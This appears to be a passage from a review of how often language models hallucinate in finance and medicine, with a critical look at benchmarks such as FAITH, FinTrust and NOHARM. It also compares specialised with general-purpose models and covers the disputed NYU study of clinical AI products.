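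Not all of these wrong answers count as hallucinations under every definition. Islam and colleagues use the word for answers that look coherent and well justified but are unfaithful to the source, while their "incorrect" category also includes calculations that are off by a small margin. They marked an answer incorrect if its reasoning contradicted the evidence, even when the final figure was right. Accuracy depended heavily on the order of the prompt, with GPT-4 Turbo answering 78% of questions correctly when the filing came before the question and 25% when it came after.

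Researchers still use FinanceBench. *AgenticRAG* (2026) includes it because its filings are long, averaging 143 pages, and *Bad Genius* (2026) uses it to test agents built on GPT-5.4. Models have clearly improved a lot since 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo got 15% of FinanceBench questions wrong even when given the right pages. In late 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 230 real requests for which it had to find its own sources, and found a hallucinated claim in 0.9% of its responses. The two tests differ too much to calculate a rate of improvement.

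### Restoring figures from annual reports

FAITH removes the search problem, because the model receives the tables that contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues took the section in which management discusses the year's results from the annual reports of 453 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They hid 2,406 figures, one at a time. Each excerpt had about 19 tables on average, and the prompt told the model whether to expect a percentage or an amount. The figures fall into four levels of difficulty:

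- **Direct lookup.** The model copies a single cell from a table.
- **Comparative calculation.** The model works with one item across periods or categories, for example to find the growth in revenue over a year.
- **Bivariate calculation.** The model combines two different items, for example to find a profit margin.
- **Multivariate calculation.** The model combines three or more items or carries out several steps. The shopping-centre investment fits here.

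The table gives error rates, with the number of hidden figures at each level.

| Model | All | Lookup (1,606) | Comparative (635) | Bivariate (135) | Multivariate (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 17.4% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 8.2% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.8% | 8.9% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.1% | 26.5% | 23.9% | 18.5% | 60% |
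| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | 52.2% | 50.1% | 56.3% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.0% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 46.7% | 90% |

Claude's 17.4% rate on comparative calculations is probably a misprint, because its overall rate of 4.4% is only possible if that rate was about 4%. The figures in the other rows are consistent with their overall rates.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors increase with the complexity of the calculation. The last column supports this, but it covers only ten figures, so Gemini's 10% is a single mistake. Three of the six models did better on bivariate calculations than on lookups. The way the levels were assigned may have contributed to this. Each model classified its own reasoning, and a figure went to the level chosen most often by the models that had restored it correctly. Figures that no model restored correctly therefore could not receive a level, which presumably explains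 why the four levels add up to 2,386 and not 2,406.

A smaller set of 300 figures, which financial experts sorted by hand, shows the expected rise in errors more clearly. GPT-4.1's error rate went from 6.1% on lookups to 12.1%, 27.3% and 62.5% on the three kinds of calculation. Claude's went from 3.8% to 6.9%, 18.2% and 62.5%. Gemini's varied the least, at 3.3%, 8.6%, 4.5% and 25%. The hardest level again has very few figures (eight).

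FAITH scores the value and the unit (the currency or percentage sign) separately and counts an answer as correct only if both are right. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored the correct value 97.8% of the time but the correct unit only 93.1%. If only the value counted, its error rate would fall from 8.1% to 2.2%, below Claude's 4.2%. A missing dollar sign is a much smaller problem than a wrong amount. Confusing millions with billions counts as a wrong value, and Llama 3.3 70B made this mistake so often that correcting it would raise its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

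The choice of figures gave three of the models an advantage. Zhang and colleagues kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that it could be worked out from the excerpt, and then tested the same three models on the remaining figures. They acknowledge that this removed some of the hardest cases. But this selection doesn't explain the gap between these models and the open-weight ones. In the smaller set, where people decided which figures were answerable, Qwen3-32B trailed the three by 22 to 27 percentage points, compared with 15 to 22 in the larger set.

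### How small errors add up

An error rate of 3% for each figure sounds low, but most financial answers need several figures. The shopping-centre calculation needs four: the purchase price, the fund's 90% interest, the listed share of the mortgage, and the percentage that this share represents. Suppose that a model reads each figure correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the answer needs *n* figures. Then

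probability that the answer is right ≤ *p*ⁿ.

Claude Sonnet 4 succeeds on 97% of direct lookups. At that rate, on a question that needs four figures, it would get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). Its final answer would be right at most that often, because it must also choose the right calculation and carry it out, which is where GPT-4.1 and Claude failed in the shopping-centre case.

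| Figures needed | Each read correctly 97% of the time | Each read correctly 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 4 | 89% | 96% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 54% | 82% |

To get all four figures in an answer right 99% of the time, a model would have to read each one correctly about 99.75% of the time.

Assuming that errors are independent is a strong assumption. A model that opens last year's report by mistake may get all four figures wrong together, and such clustering makes a fully correct answer more likely for the same error rate per figure. If each of the four figures has a 97% chance of being read correctly, the chance of reading them all correctly is 97% when errors always occur together. It can't fall below 88%, because the chance of at least one error is at most four times 3%, or 12%. The assumption therefore makes limited difference for a handful of figures, but it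 matters a lot for a report with a hundred.

### Questions with the numbers removed

Every question in FAITH has an answer that can be found. In *FinTrust*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions that can't be answered, by taking 1,000 questions about financial documents and deleting the numbers needed to answer them. The correct response is "None", and any figure counts as a hallucination. The models also had to state whether they were certain. In a separate test with 800 answerable questions, the models calculated results from financial documents, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the results were correct.

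| Model | Type | Invented an answer | Invented it and was certain | Calculations correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 18.9% | 15.6% | 61.2% |
| o4-mini | closed | 21.5% | 21.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 31.6% | 30.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | closed | 36.9% | 34.5% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | open-weight | 18.4% | 17.3% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open-weight | 21.5% | 21.4% | 55.9% |
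| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 22.7% | 20.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open-weight | 38.5% | 37.8% | 59.0% |
| DianJin-R1 | finance-specialised | 25.3% | 24.1% | 39.2% |
| Fin-R1 | finance-specialised | 28.7% | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 | finance-specialised | 31.2% | 24.7% | 58.2% |

The three groups invented answers at similar rates, averaging 27% for the closed models, 25% for the general-purpose open-weight models and 28% for the finance-specialised ones. Their average scores on the calculations differed much more, at 63%, 55% and 43% respectively. Hu and colleagues think two of the finance-specialised models probably scored low because they have only about 7 billion parameters. XuanYuan-FinX1, which has 70 billion, calculated about as well as the general-purpose open-weight models.

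Models that calculate well evidently aren't always good at detecting when a number is missing, and vice versa. Qwen3-235B invented the fewest answers but calculated worst of the eight general-purpose models. GPT-4.1 mini had the second-best calculation score but invented nearly twice as many answers as Qwen.

Asking the model whether it is sure also gives little protection. For every model, at least 79% of the invented answers came with a claim of certainty, and for Fin-R1 almost all of them did. Most models abstained when they were uncertain. The exception was GPT-4.1 mini, which was uncertain in fewer than 3% of cases and gave a figure anyway in nearly all of them.

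These percentages apply only when the figure is missing, so the rate in ordinary use depends on how often that happens, as with the false details planted in medical prompts. The figure could easily be missing when a retrieval system returns the wrong page. In FinanceBench, GPT-4 Turbo gave no answer to two thirds of the questions when it relied on a search across all the filings.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

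A bank could try to catch such errors by having one model check another's answers. Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) tested in *PHANTOM* whether models can do this for long financial documents. They started with short passages, each paired with a question and a correct or hallucinated answer, and had people validate them. Then they expanded the passages to various lengths and moved the relevant information to different positions. The question and answer stay the same, so if a model detects a hallucination in the short version but misses it in the long one, the cause must be the extra text or the position of the evidence. Models without special training had severe difficulty with the long versions. Fine-tuning open-weight models on the dataset gave promising results.

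Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Comprehension to Reasoning*, also asked models to correct the mistakes. Their Chinese-language benchmark, FinReasoning, is modelled on the work of an analyst who writes research reports. For one of its three parts, they generated 1,800 long financial texts and inserted one to three errors into each. The errors were misused terms, wrong facts or broken chains of reasoning. The model had to locate the faulty sentence, explain the error and write a corrected version. Zhu and colleagues report that models explain errors better than they correct them, by 20.2 points for terminology, 9.7 for facts and 24.3 for logic.

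This finding depends heavily on the scoring method. The scores for explaining and for correcting are each the average of three measures. Two measure how similar the model's text is to a reference answer, and the third uses DeepSeek-V3 as a judge.

| Inserted error | Locating | Explaining | Correcting | Explaining, judge only | Correcting, judge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 20.6 | 61.1 | 40.9 | 49.9 | 50.4 |
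| Fact | 40.0 | 63.9 | 54.3 | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| Logic | 21.5 | 62.5 | 38.1 | 62.8 | 62.2 |

(The scores are averages over 19 models, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

According to the judge, the models corrected errors about as well as they explained them. Corrections scored lower than explanations only on the two similarity measures, which penalize a sound correction if its wording differs from the reference. The gap is widest for logic errors, which isn't surprising, since a faulty argument can be corrected in many ways. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models lack the structured financial reasoning to correct errors they can explain, but the judge's scores don't support this. The models were weakest at finding the faulty sentence, which is the most important task for a checker.

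In another part of FinReasoning, models work with a database of Chinese share prices and company accounts. The average score fell from 79.8 for checking a stated figure to 57.6 for calculating an indicator and 50.9 for applying a rule that needs several steps. This pattern agrees with the results from the smaller, hand-sorted set in FAITH. Some of the lost points don't reflect false statements, because a model also loses credit when it fails to return its answer in the required format. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-R1 produced a usable answer only 38.8% of the time, so it scored 22.5 even though 60.6% of its answers were correct.

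### Accuracy on analysts' work

The best-known current scores in finance measure accuracy and come from Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of models. Experts from banks, hedge funds and start-ups wrote 537 questions for the first version of its agent test, each requiring several documents to answer (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025, *Finance Agent Benchmark*). OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% on that version, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.7 led a revised version in May 2026 with 64.37%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*.

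Vals AI then made the test harder. The new version, *Finance Agent v2*, has 927 questions, and the published scores come from 450 that the company keeps private. The agent can search filings and the web, use a calculator and look up past share prices. Three judge models compare each answer with a list of checks, and an answer that fails any check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero.

In the June 2026 results of AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.31% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.92%. By the end of August the top score had reached 60.60%. When an answer had to pass every check, no model in the June results exceeded 46%. The best scores were above 70% for summarising filings and analysing earnings, but only about 23% for financial modelling and for comparing past takeovers. Those last two categories need long chains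 of calculation, so compounding errors probably contribute to the low scores.

Vals AI's *CorpFin* tests how well models understand long credit agreements. Claude Opus 5 came first in August 2026 with 73.19%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have levelled off. They levelled off well below 100%, which may mean some of the questions models still get wrong are ambiguous.

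As with HealthBench, subtracting one of these scores from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, because a model can also lose points by running out of time or reading a question differently from its writer. One of Vals AI's sample questions asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay a rebate to its policyholders in 2020 or 2025. The expected answer was no for both years. The model wrote that Centene as a whole had not owed a rebate but that some of its local plans had paid them, and it cited a payment of $87.5 million in Missouri. It received 60 points out of 100. It lost the other 40 because it read the question differently, and none of the checks it missed involved an invented figure. *Fin-RATE* (2026), another test on company filings, sorts the models' mistakes by type, unlike the Vals AI scores.

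### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Zhou and colleagues, whose Pop Mart example opened this section, measured hallucinations in current agents. They collected 230 real requests, most of them in Chinese, and split every response into separate factual claims. An auditing model first checked whether anything the agent had retrieved or calculated supported the claim, then looked for outside evidence. A claim counted as hallucinated only if the agent had no support for it and the outside evidence contradicted it.

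This narrow definition leaves out the inflation figure from the reading notes, which was false but came from a source the agent had found. It also leaves out true statements made from memory, which made up 14.8% of GPT-6 Astra's claims. A stricter test that required a source for every claim would give a far higher rate for the same responses.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and controls what it sees. The table shows eight of them.

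| Model and harness | Claims per response | Hallucinated claims | Responses with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32 | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 46 | 0.09% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | 56 | 0.20% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini CLI | 85 | 0.23% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex CLI | 70 | 0.26% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi | 73 | 0.45% | 22.2% |
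| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 41.7% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49 | 2.13% | 47.0% |

A low hallucination rate per claim can still produce a high rate per response when responses contain many claims. DeepSeek with the Pi harness hallucinated on only 0.62% of its claims, but it made 127 claims in a typical response. If the errors were independent, 55% of its responses would contain at least one. The actual figure was 42%, so the errors cluster in some responses.

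DeepSeek did much better with Codex CLI than with Pi. Its responses were shorter, and its hallucination rate per claim was less than half as high. It also worked far longer, with a median of 75 tool calls and an average of nearly 15 minutes per response, compared with 20 calls and about two minutes with Pi. The instructions and tools also differed, so the extra searching may not fully explain the improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 hallucinated in 10.9% to 21.7% of responses, depending on which of four harnesses it used. A hallucination rate for either model in finance therefore means little unless the harness is also named.

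The audit also changed the ranking. DeepSeek with Pi ranked first among the 18 combinations when responses were scored only against a checklist of what a good answer should contain, although more than four in ten of its responses contained a hallucinated claim. After deductions for factual errors, it dropped to fourth, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex CLI rose from fifth to first. When financial experts compared pairs of answers that the two scores ranked in opposite orders, they agreed with the audited score 66% of the time and with the checklist score 20% of the time.

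The lowest rates are based on very few cases. GPT-6 Astra's 0.9% is two responses out of 230, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.2%. The auditing model agreed with experts on 91.6% of the claims for which it had to weigh outside evidence, so it may have missed some false ones. An investor would still have to check at least one statement in 13.5% of GPT-6 Astra's responses, counting both hallucinated claims and those the auditing model could neither confirm nor refute.

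## Specialised models against general-purpose models

In tests of current models, general-purpose models have the lowest hallucination rates in both medicine and finance. This alone doesn't show that specialised training is useless, because few of the tests included specialised models, and those models were usually smaller or older than the general-purpose ones. To find out whether medical training reduces hallucinations, researchers need to compare models that differ in little else.

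### Eleven models on seven medical tasks

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in medicine, but they controlled for very little. They tested seven general-purpose and four medical models on seven tasks. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

The scores of the general-purpose and medical models hardly overlapped. Kim and colleagues report a Mann–Whitney U of 27, which here is the number of pairings in which the general-purpose model scored higher than the medical one. Groups of seven and four models make 28 pairings, so a medical model scored higher in only one.

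Asking the models to reason step by step before answering significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. The share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses without a hallucination rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, while the share for medical models such as MedGemma ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. Letting models search for information also helped, though an earlier version of the study notes that retrieval is less effective when a model cannot easily reconcile the retrieved text with what it has already learned.

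Physicians then read models' answers about case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, highlighted each remaining hallucination, and gave it a type and a level of risk. In one answer, a model wrongly reported an irregular pulse among the emergency department findings. The physicians attributed 64 to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

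If that is right, more medical text would not prevent most of these errors. But the result partly reflects the choice of tasks. The models had to put the events of a case in chronological order, interpret laboratory results and propose diagnoses, with the case record in front of them. Ordering events tests temporal reasoning, and a model that can read the patient's history relies less on its own medical knowledge, so gaps in that knowledge are less likely to show. Testing recall of drug doses would presumably produce a different mix of errors. Fan and colleagues use a stricter definition of hallucination that excludes faulty reasoning, and many of these errors would not meet it.

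Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians in several countries. Of those who answered, 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients. Clinicians who have seen hallucinations may be more willing to fill in a survey about them. The answers also concern AI tools in general, so they don't help to compare specialised and general-purpose models.

### Size and age

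Across its versions, the study has covered the general-purpose models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two generations of Gemini, and the medical models Meditron, Med-Alpaca and MedGemma. The medical models are much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Med-Alpaca comes in versions with 7 and 13 billion, MedGemma with 4 and 27 billion, and Meditron with 7 and 70 billion. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of o3-mini and Gemini, but these models are very unlikely to be as small as Med-Alpaca.

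Meditron and Med-Alpaca also date from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. In the earlier version of the study, Kim and colleagues describe the recent models as resistant to hallucination from the start, and group the medical models with "previous models" that often started with low resistance. Older general-purpose models had the same weakness, which suggests that age mattered at least as much as medical training.

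Size has a clear effect in some tests, such as the textbook study by Colelough and colleagues, where larger models hallucinated less. Because the 25-point gap is between large new models and small, often older ones, it is weak evidence that medical training made the four medical models worse. It is still good evidence that a hospital choosing among these eleven should pick a general-purpose model.

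### Image-reading models of the same size

One benchmark removes the difference in size. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, tested ten vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Their 1,000 questions cover CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and pathology images such as tissue under a microscope. There are 250 questions of each of four types:

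- an ordinary question about the image
- a question paired with the wrong kind of image, such as one about a heart tracing shown with a brain scan
- a question that takes something false for granted
- a question that openly suggests a false clinical claim

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Type | Ordinary | Wrong image | False premise | False suggestion | Overall |
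|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | general | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | medical | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | general | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | medical | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | medical | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | general | 55.6 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | general | 62.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 38.0 | 72.9 |

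Cao and Peng compare two general-purpose models with medical models of the same size, LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-Med at 7 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with MedGemma at 4 billion. The general-purpose model did better on every kind of image, by 20 to 40 points in the first pair and by 29 to 46 points in the second.

Most of the difference comes from questions with a false premise, on which Qwen3-VL 4B beat MedGemma 4B by 72 points, compared with 14 points on ordinary questions. MedGemma 4B can evidently answer a fair number of questions about medical images but rarely flags a false premise, much like the models that accepted the invented blood tests in the vignette study by Omar and colleagues.

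LLaVA-Med got none of the 250 false-premise questions right. A model that picked answers at random would get some right, so LLaVA-Med either accepted every premise or failed to answer in the form the test expected. Its overall score of 7.5% may reflect how well it follows instructions more than its tendency towards medical hallucination.

The same table gives an idea of how much a model's size and age can matter. The two MedGemma models did equally well on ordinary questions, but the larger one caught 70.0% of the false premises while the smaller caught 2.4%, and its overall score was 30 points higher. Qwen3-VL 8B, one generation newer than Qwen2-VL 7B and almost the same size, scored 33 points higher. Both differences are larger than the 25-point gap between general-purpose and medical models in Kim and colleagues' study. The tests are too different to subtract one gap from another, but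 either size or age could plausibly produce a gap like theirs even if medical training did no harm.

MedGemma 4B and Qwen3-VL 4B both came out in 2025, so age does not explain why MedGemma trails by so much. But Cao and Peng did not compare either medical model with its own base model. Google made MedGemma from Gemma 3, which they did not test, and LLaVA-Med appeared in June 2023, before LLaVA-1.5 existed. The scores therefore combine the effect of medical training with every other difference between the model families. Cao and Peng conclude that fine-tuning on medical data gives "an illusion of progress" because it adds knowledge but reduces robustness. Their data fit that explanation, but also the simpler one that Qwen3-VL was a better model to begin with.

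The benchmark also shows that a larger medical model can perform nearly as well as the leading general-purpose models. When Cao and Peng ranked the models on each of the 20 combinations of image and question type, MedGemma 27B was not significantly behind the leaders, Qwen3-VL 8B and GPT-4o, though it has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3-VL 8B.

An earlier benchmark, *MedVH*, by Zishan Gu, Changchang Yin and colleagues, found that medical models hallucinated more than general-purpose ones, even though they did better on standard medical tasks. Choosing a model by its score on those tasks would have favoured one more likely to hallucinate. The main hallucination tests used chest X-rays and included mismatched images, invalid answer choices and false clinical premises. Many of the medical models had been fine-tuned on small datasets, so the finding may not extend to models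 with more thorough medical training.

### Medical models beside their own base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Daniel Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared medical models with their own base models, using the best prompt for each model because wording that suits one can handicap another. Most of the medical models did not consistently beat their base models at answering medical questions. The study measured accuracy, not hallucination, and its models are now several generations old, so it is mainly useful as a warning about method. A medical model that beats some other general-purpose model may owe its lead to a strong base model or a prompt that happens to suit it.

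Evidence in favour of medical training comes from Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. They gave 15 models 131 prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had always hallucinated. An automatic detector then examined each answer. In the detector, GPT-4o coordinates seven copies of o3, each of which looks for one kind of error:

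- false or outdated medical facts
- wrong or invented citations
- faulty reasoning
- neglect or distortion of the context
- unsafe recommendations
- failure to follow instructions
- other inaccuracies

The two medical models, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1, hallucinated in 64% of cases on average, and the general-purpose models in 67%. With 131 prompts, the rate for a single model is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, so the 3-point difference between the groups is weak evidence that medical models hallucinate less.

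However, the medical models did better than the 3-point gap suggests. The general-purpose group includes closed models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and closed models hallucinated less on this test, averaging 62.6% compared with 72.5% for open-weight models. MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1 are both open-weight. Their rate of 64% was more than 8 points below the open-weight average and close to the closed-model average. MedGemma 27B hallucinated in 65.1% of cases, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-32B and 80.2% for QwQ-32B, two slightly larger general-purpose models. Pan and colleagues found no relation between a model's size and its hallucination rate.

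They also tested Gemma 3, the model MedGemma is based on, and MedGemma did significantly better in every category of error. This is the most direct evidence that medical training can reduce hallucinations, though MedGemma did badly in the other two studies. The results don't necessarily conflict. MedGemma could improve on Gemma 3 and still do worse than Qwen3-VL or Gemini 2.5 Pro if Gemma 3 was weaker than they were. The tasks also differ, because Cao and Peng used images and many of their questions tested whether a model would object to a false premise.

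A single pair of models can't show that medical training generally helps. Google made both Gemma 3 and MedGemma, and it has far more data and computing power than the university groups behind many earlier medical models. The detector is also imperfect, having correctly judged 81.9% of a set of 260 answers, about half of which were known to contain hallucinations. Pan and colleagues adjusted their rates for its mistakes, but this can't remove a bias towards one model's style. The seven categories also include disobeyed instructions and unsafe advice, so MedGemma could improve its score without stating fewer falsehoods, although it did improve on factual errors too.

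Pan and colleagues' results on reasoning seem to contradict those of Kim and colleagues. Models that reason at length before answering hallucinated in 68.7% of cases, and the others in 64.7%. Reasoning models made more errors of logic, context and citation, apparently because a false premise early in the reasoning carried through to the answer. But Pan and colleagues compared different models, and their reasoning group included the two weak performers Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Kim and colleagues changed the prompt and kept the model the same, which is a better way to measure the effect of reasoning.

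Detecting other models' hallucinations is a separate skill. Pandit and colleagues found that general-purpose models can outperform medically fine-tuned ones at it when given the relevant knowledge.

Finance has less evidence of this kind. Kang and Liu found that FinMA did worse than its base model, but this is a single model from 2023. In FinTrust, the finance-specialised models did no better than the general-purpose ones when figures were missing. Fin-RATE extends the comparison to questions about company filings. None of the three shows a specialised finance model hallucinating less than its own base model, as the MedGemma result does for medicine.

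### Clinical products against general-purpose models

Most doctors use finished products rather than choosing between MedGemma and Gemma 3. These products add retrieval from medical literature, a design for clinicians and often a list of references. The best known is OpenEvidence. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's own estimate that about 40% of physicians use it. Another product, UpToDate Expert AI, comes from Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns the long-established clinical reference UpToDate.

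In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of these two products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Its senior author was Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health in New York. Dennstädt describes the study's three stages in detail in *Medicine*, an article for the technology site heise.

The first stage used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 tasks from HealthBench, and a panel of three AI models judged the answers. The third used 100 anonymised queries that doctors had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during their work. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer. This stage also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search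 results.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general-purpose models came first at every stage, though sometimes narrowly. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. On HealthBench, the gap was at least 14 points. On the doctors' queries, the two clinical products did about as well as a free search summary. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* adds that the general-purpose models led on most individual queries as well as on average.

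None of these scores is a hallucination rate. MedQA measures knowledge, and HealthBench also rewards completeness and communication. The physicians' ratings for correctness are the closest to one, but the published averages combine them with the other three qualities. The physicians found no significant difference in safety between the systems. Their comments on OpenEvidence and AI Overview often mentioned incomplete content and omissions that could affect safety, which are serious faults but don't involve false statements.

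Refusals complicate the result for UpToDate Expert AI, which declined to answer 19% of the doctors' queries. The general-purpose models declined 1 to 3%. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, 1, then the average for the queries that UpToDate did answer would be

(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 ≈ 3.68,

which is about level with Gemini. That is an extreme assumption, because a refusal is hardly unsafe, and if the researchers left refusals out of the averages then no correction applies. But a system that abstains often can easily score low for helpfulness while hallucinating less than its rivals.

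The study also provides little evidence about the effect of medical training. TechTarget notes that the companies don't disclose their products' architectures, base models or training, so OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI may differ from GPT-5.2 in the underlying model, the retrieval, the instructions or all three. Oermann points out that retrieval can fetch the wrong references. The researchers suspect that the general-purpose models benefited from broader training data and faster development.

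### The vendors' replies

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Its main scientific objection is contamination, meaning that general-purpose models may have seen the MedQA and HealthBench questions and answers in training, since both are public. OpenEvidence says it chose not to train on them. The journal's reviewers had raised the same problem, and the researchers added the 100 doctors' queries in response. Those queries were unpublished, so no model could have learned the answers in advance. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, considered this stage the most convincing, though Ghassemi thought overall ratings would favour general-purpose models because they write more fluently.

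The company also alleged a conflict of interest. It says the NYU researchers asked for programmatic access to OpenEvidence to help build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by their results. The physicians who rated the answers didn't know which system had produced them, so a conflict could hardly have influenced their ratings directly. But it could have influenced which 100 queries the researchers selected, and OpenEvidence complains that they were not open about how they selected them.

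Wolters Kluwer was more moderate in its criticism, calling the sample limited and impossible to reproduce and saying that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for the right answers. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the company's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, objected that language models "tend to reward family resemblance" when they grade HealthBench. Such a bias could inflate the gap on HealthBench, but not the gap on the doctors' queries, which people graded.

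Three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, which they published less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence and 187 from HealthBench. In blind tests, 149 physicians compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. On the OpenEvidence questions, they rated OpenEvidence higher on five measures, including accuracy, the quality of its sources and how easily they could verify an answer.

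Feng's study used more questions, more physicians and newer general-purpose models than the NYU study. It also depended on OpenEvidence, which supplied the questions, helped design and carry out the data collection, and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for the company.

In both studies, the questions came from doctors using the kind of tool that won, which gave that side an advantage. NYU's doctors had typed their queries into a version of GPT, and Feng's physicians had used OpenEvidence. Oermann says that the NYU queries tended to be short, while those in Feng's study were far longer. Doctors also choose a tool to suit the question. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A sample of questions from either tool's users will therefore contain more of what that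 tool is good at. A fair comparison would collect doctors' questions before they chose a tool.

NOHARM, a benchmark from the research network ARISE, comes close to that. Its more than 1,000 questions come from real consultations that doctors sent to specialists. The researchers rated how much harm each plausible response could do. Clinical AI companies seldom offer the programmatic access that lets researchers run hundreds of queries automatically, so at first the team typed in 100 questions by hand. After the team published sample cases and its grading rules, OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health agreed to provide access. The results do not include UpToDate Expert AI.

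According to Palmer, the clinical products made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. The differences among the four clinical products were not significant. No vendor supplied the questions, which makes this the strongest evidence in favour of specialised products.

This result is still not evidence about hallucination in the narrow sense. The most common severe error was leaving out a critical recommendation, and a product that retrieves treatment guidelines has an obvious advantage at including every step. The same product could cite a real guideline for a dose that the guideline doesn't contain, and a test dominated by omissions would reveal little about such errors.

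## How training on domain text changes a model's errors

Specialised training can make a model hallucinate less or more. MedGemma hallucinated less than its base model, while FinMA hallucinated more than its own. The difference comes partly from what each stage of training rewards.

### From a general model to a specialised one

In *Golden Touchstone*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) present Touchstone-GPT, a financial model for English and Chinese. They started from Qwen-2-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages.

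1. **Continued pretraining.** The model trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from textbooks, encyclopedias, research reports, news and market analysis. This stage rewards a model for continuing financial text the way its authors did, whether or not they were right.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The model then trained on about 300,000 instructions, each paired with a reference response. Training made the words of that response more probable. If the response states a fact, the model gets the same push towards stating it whether or not it already had any knowledge of the fact.

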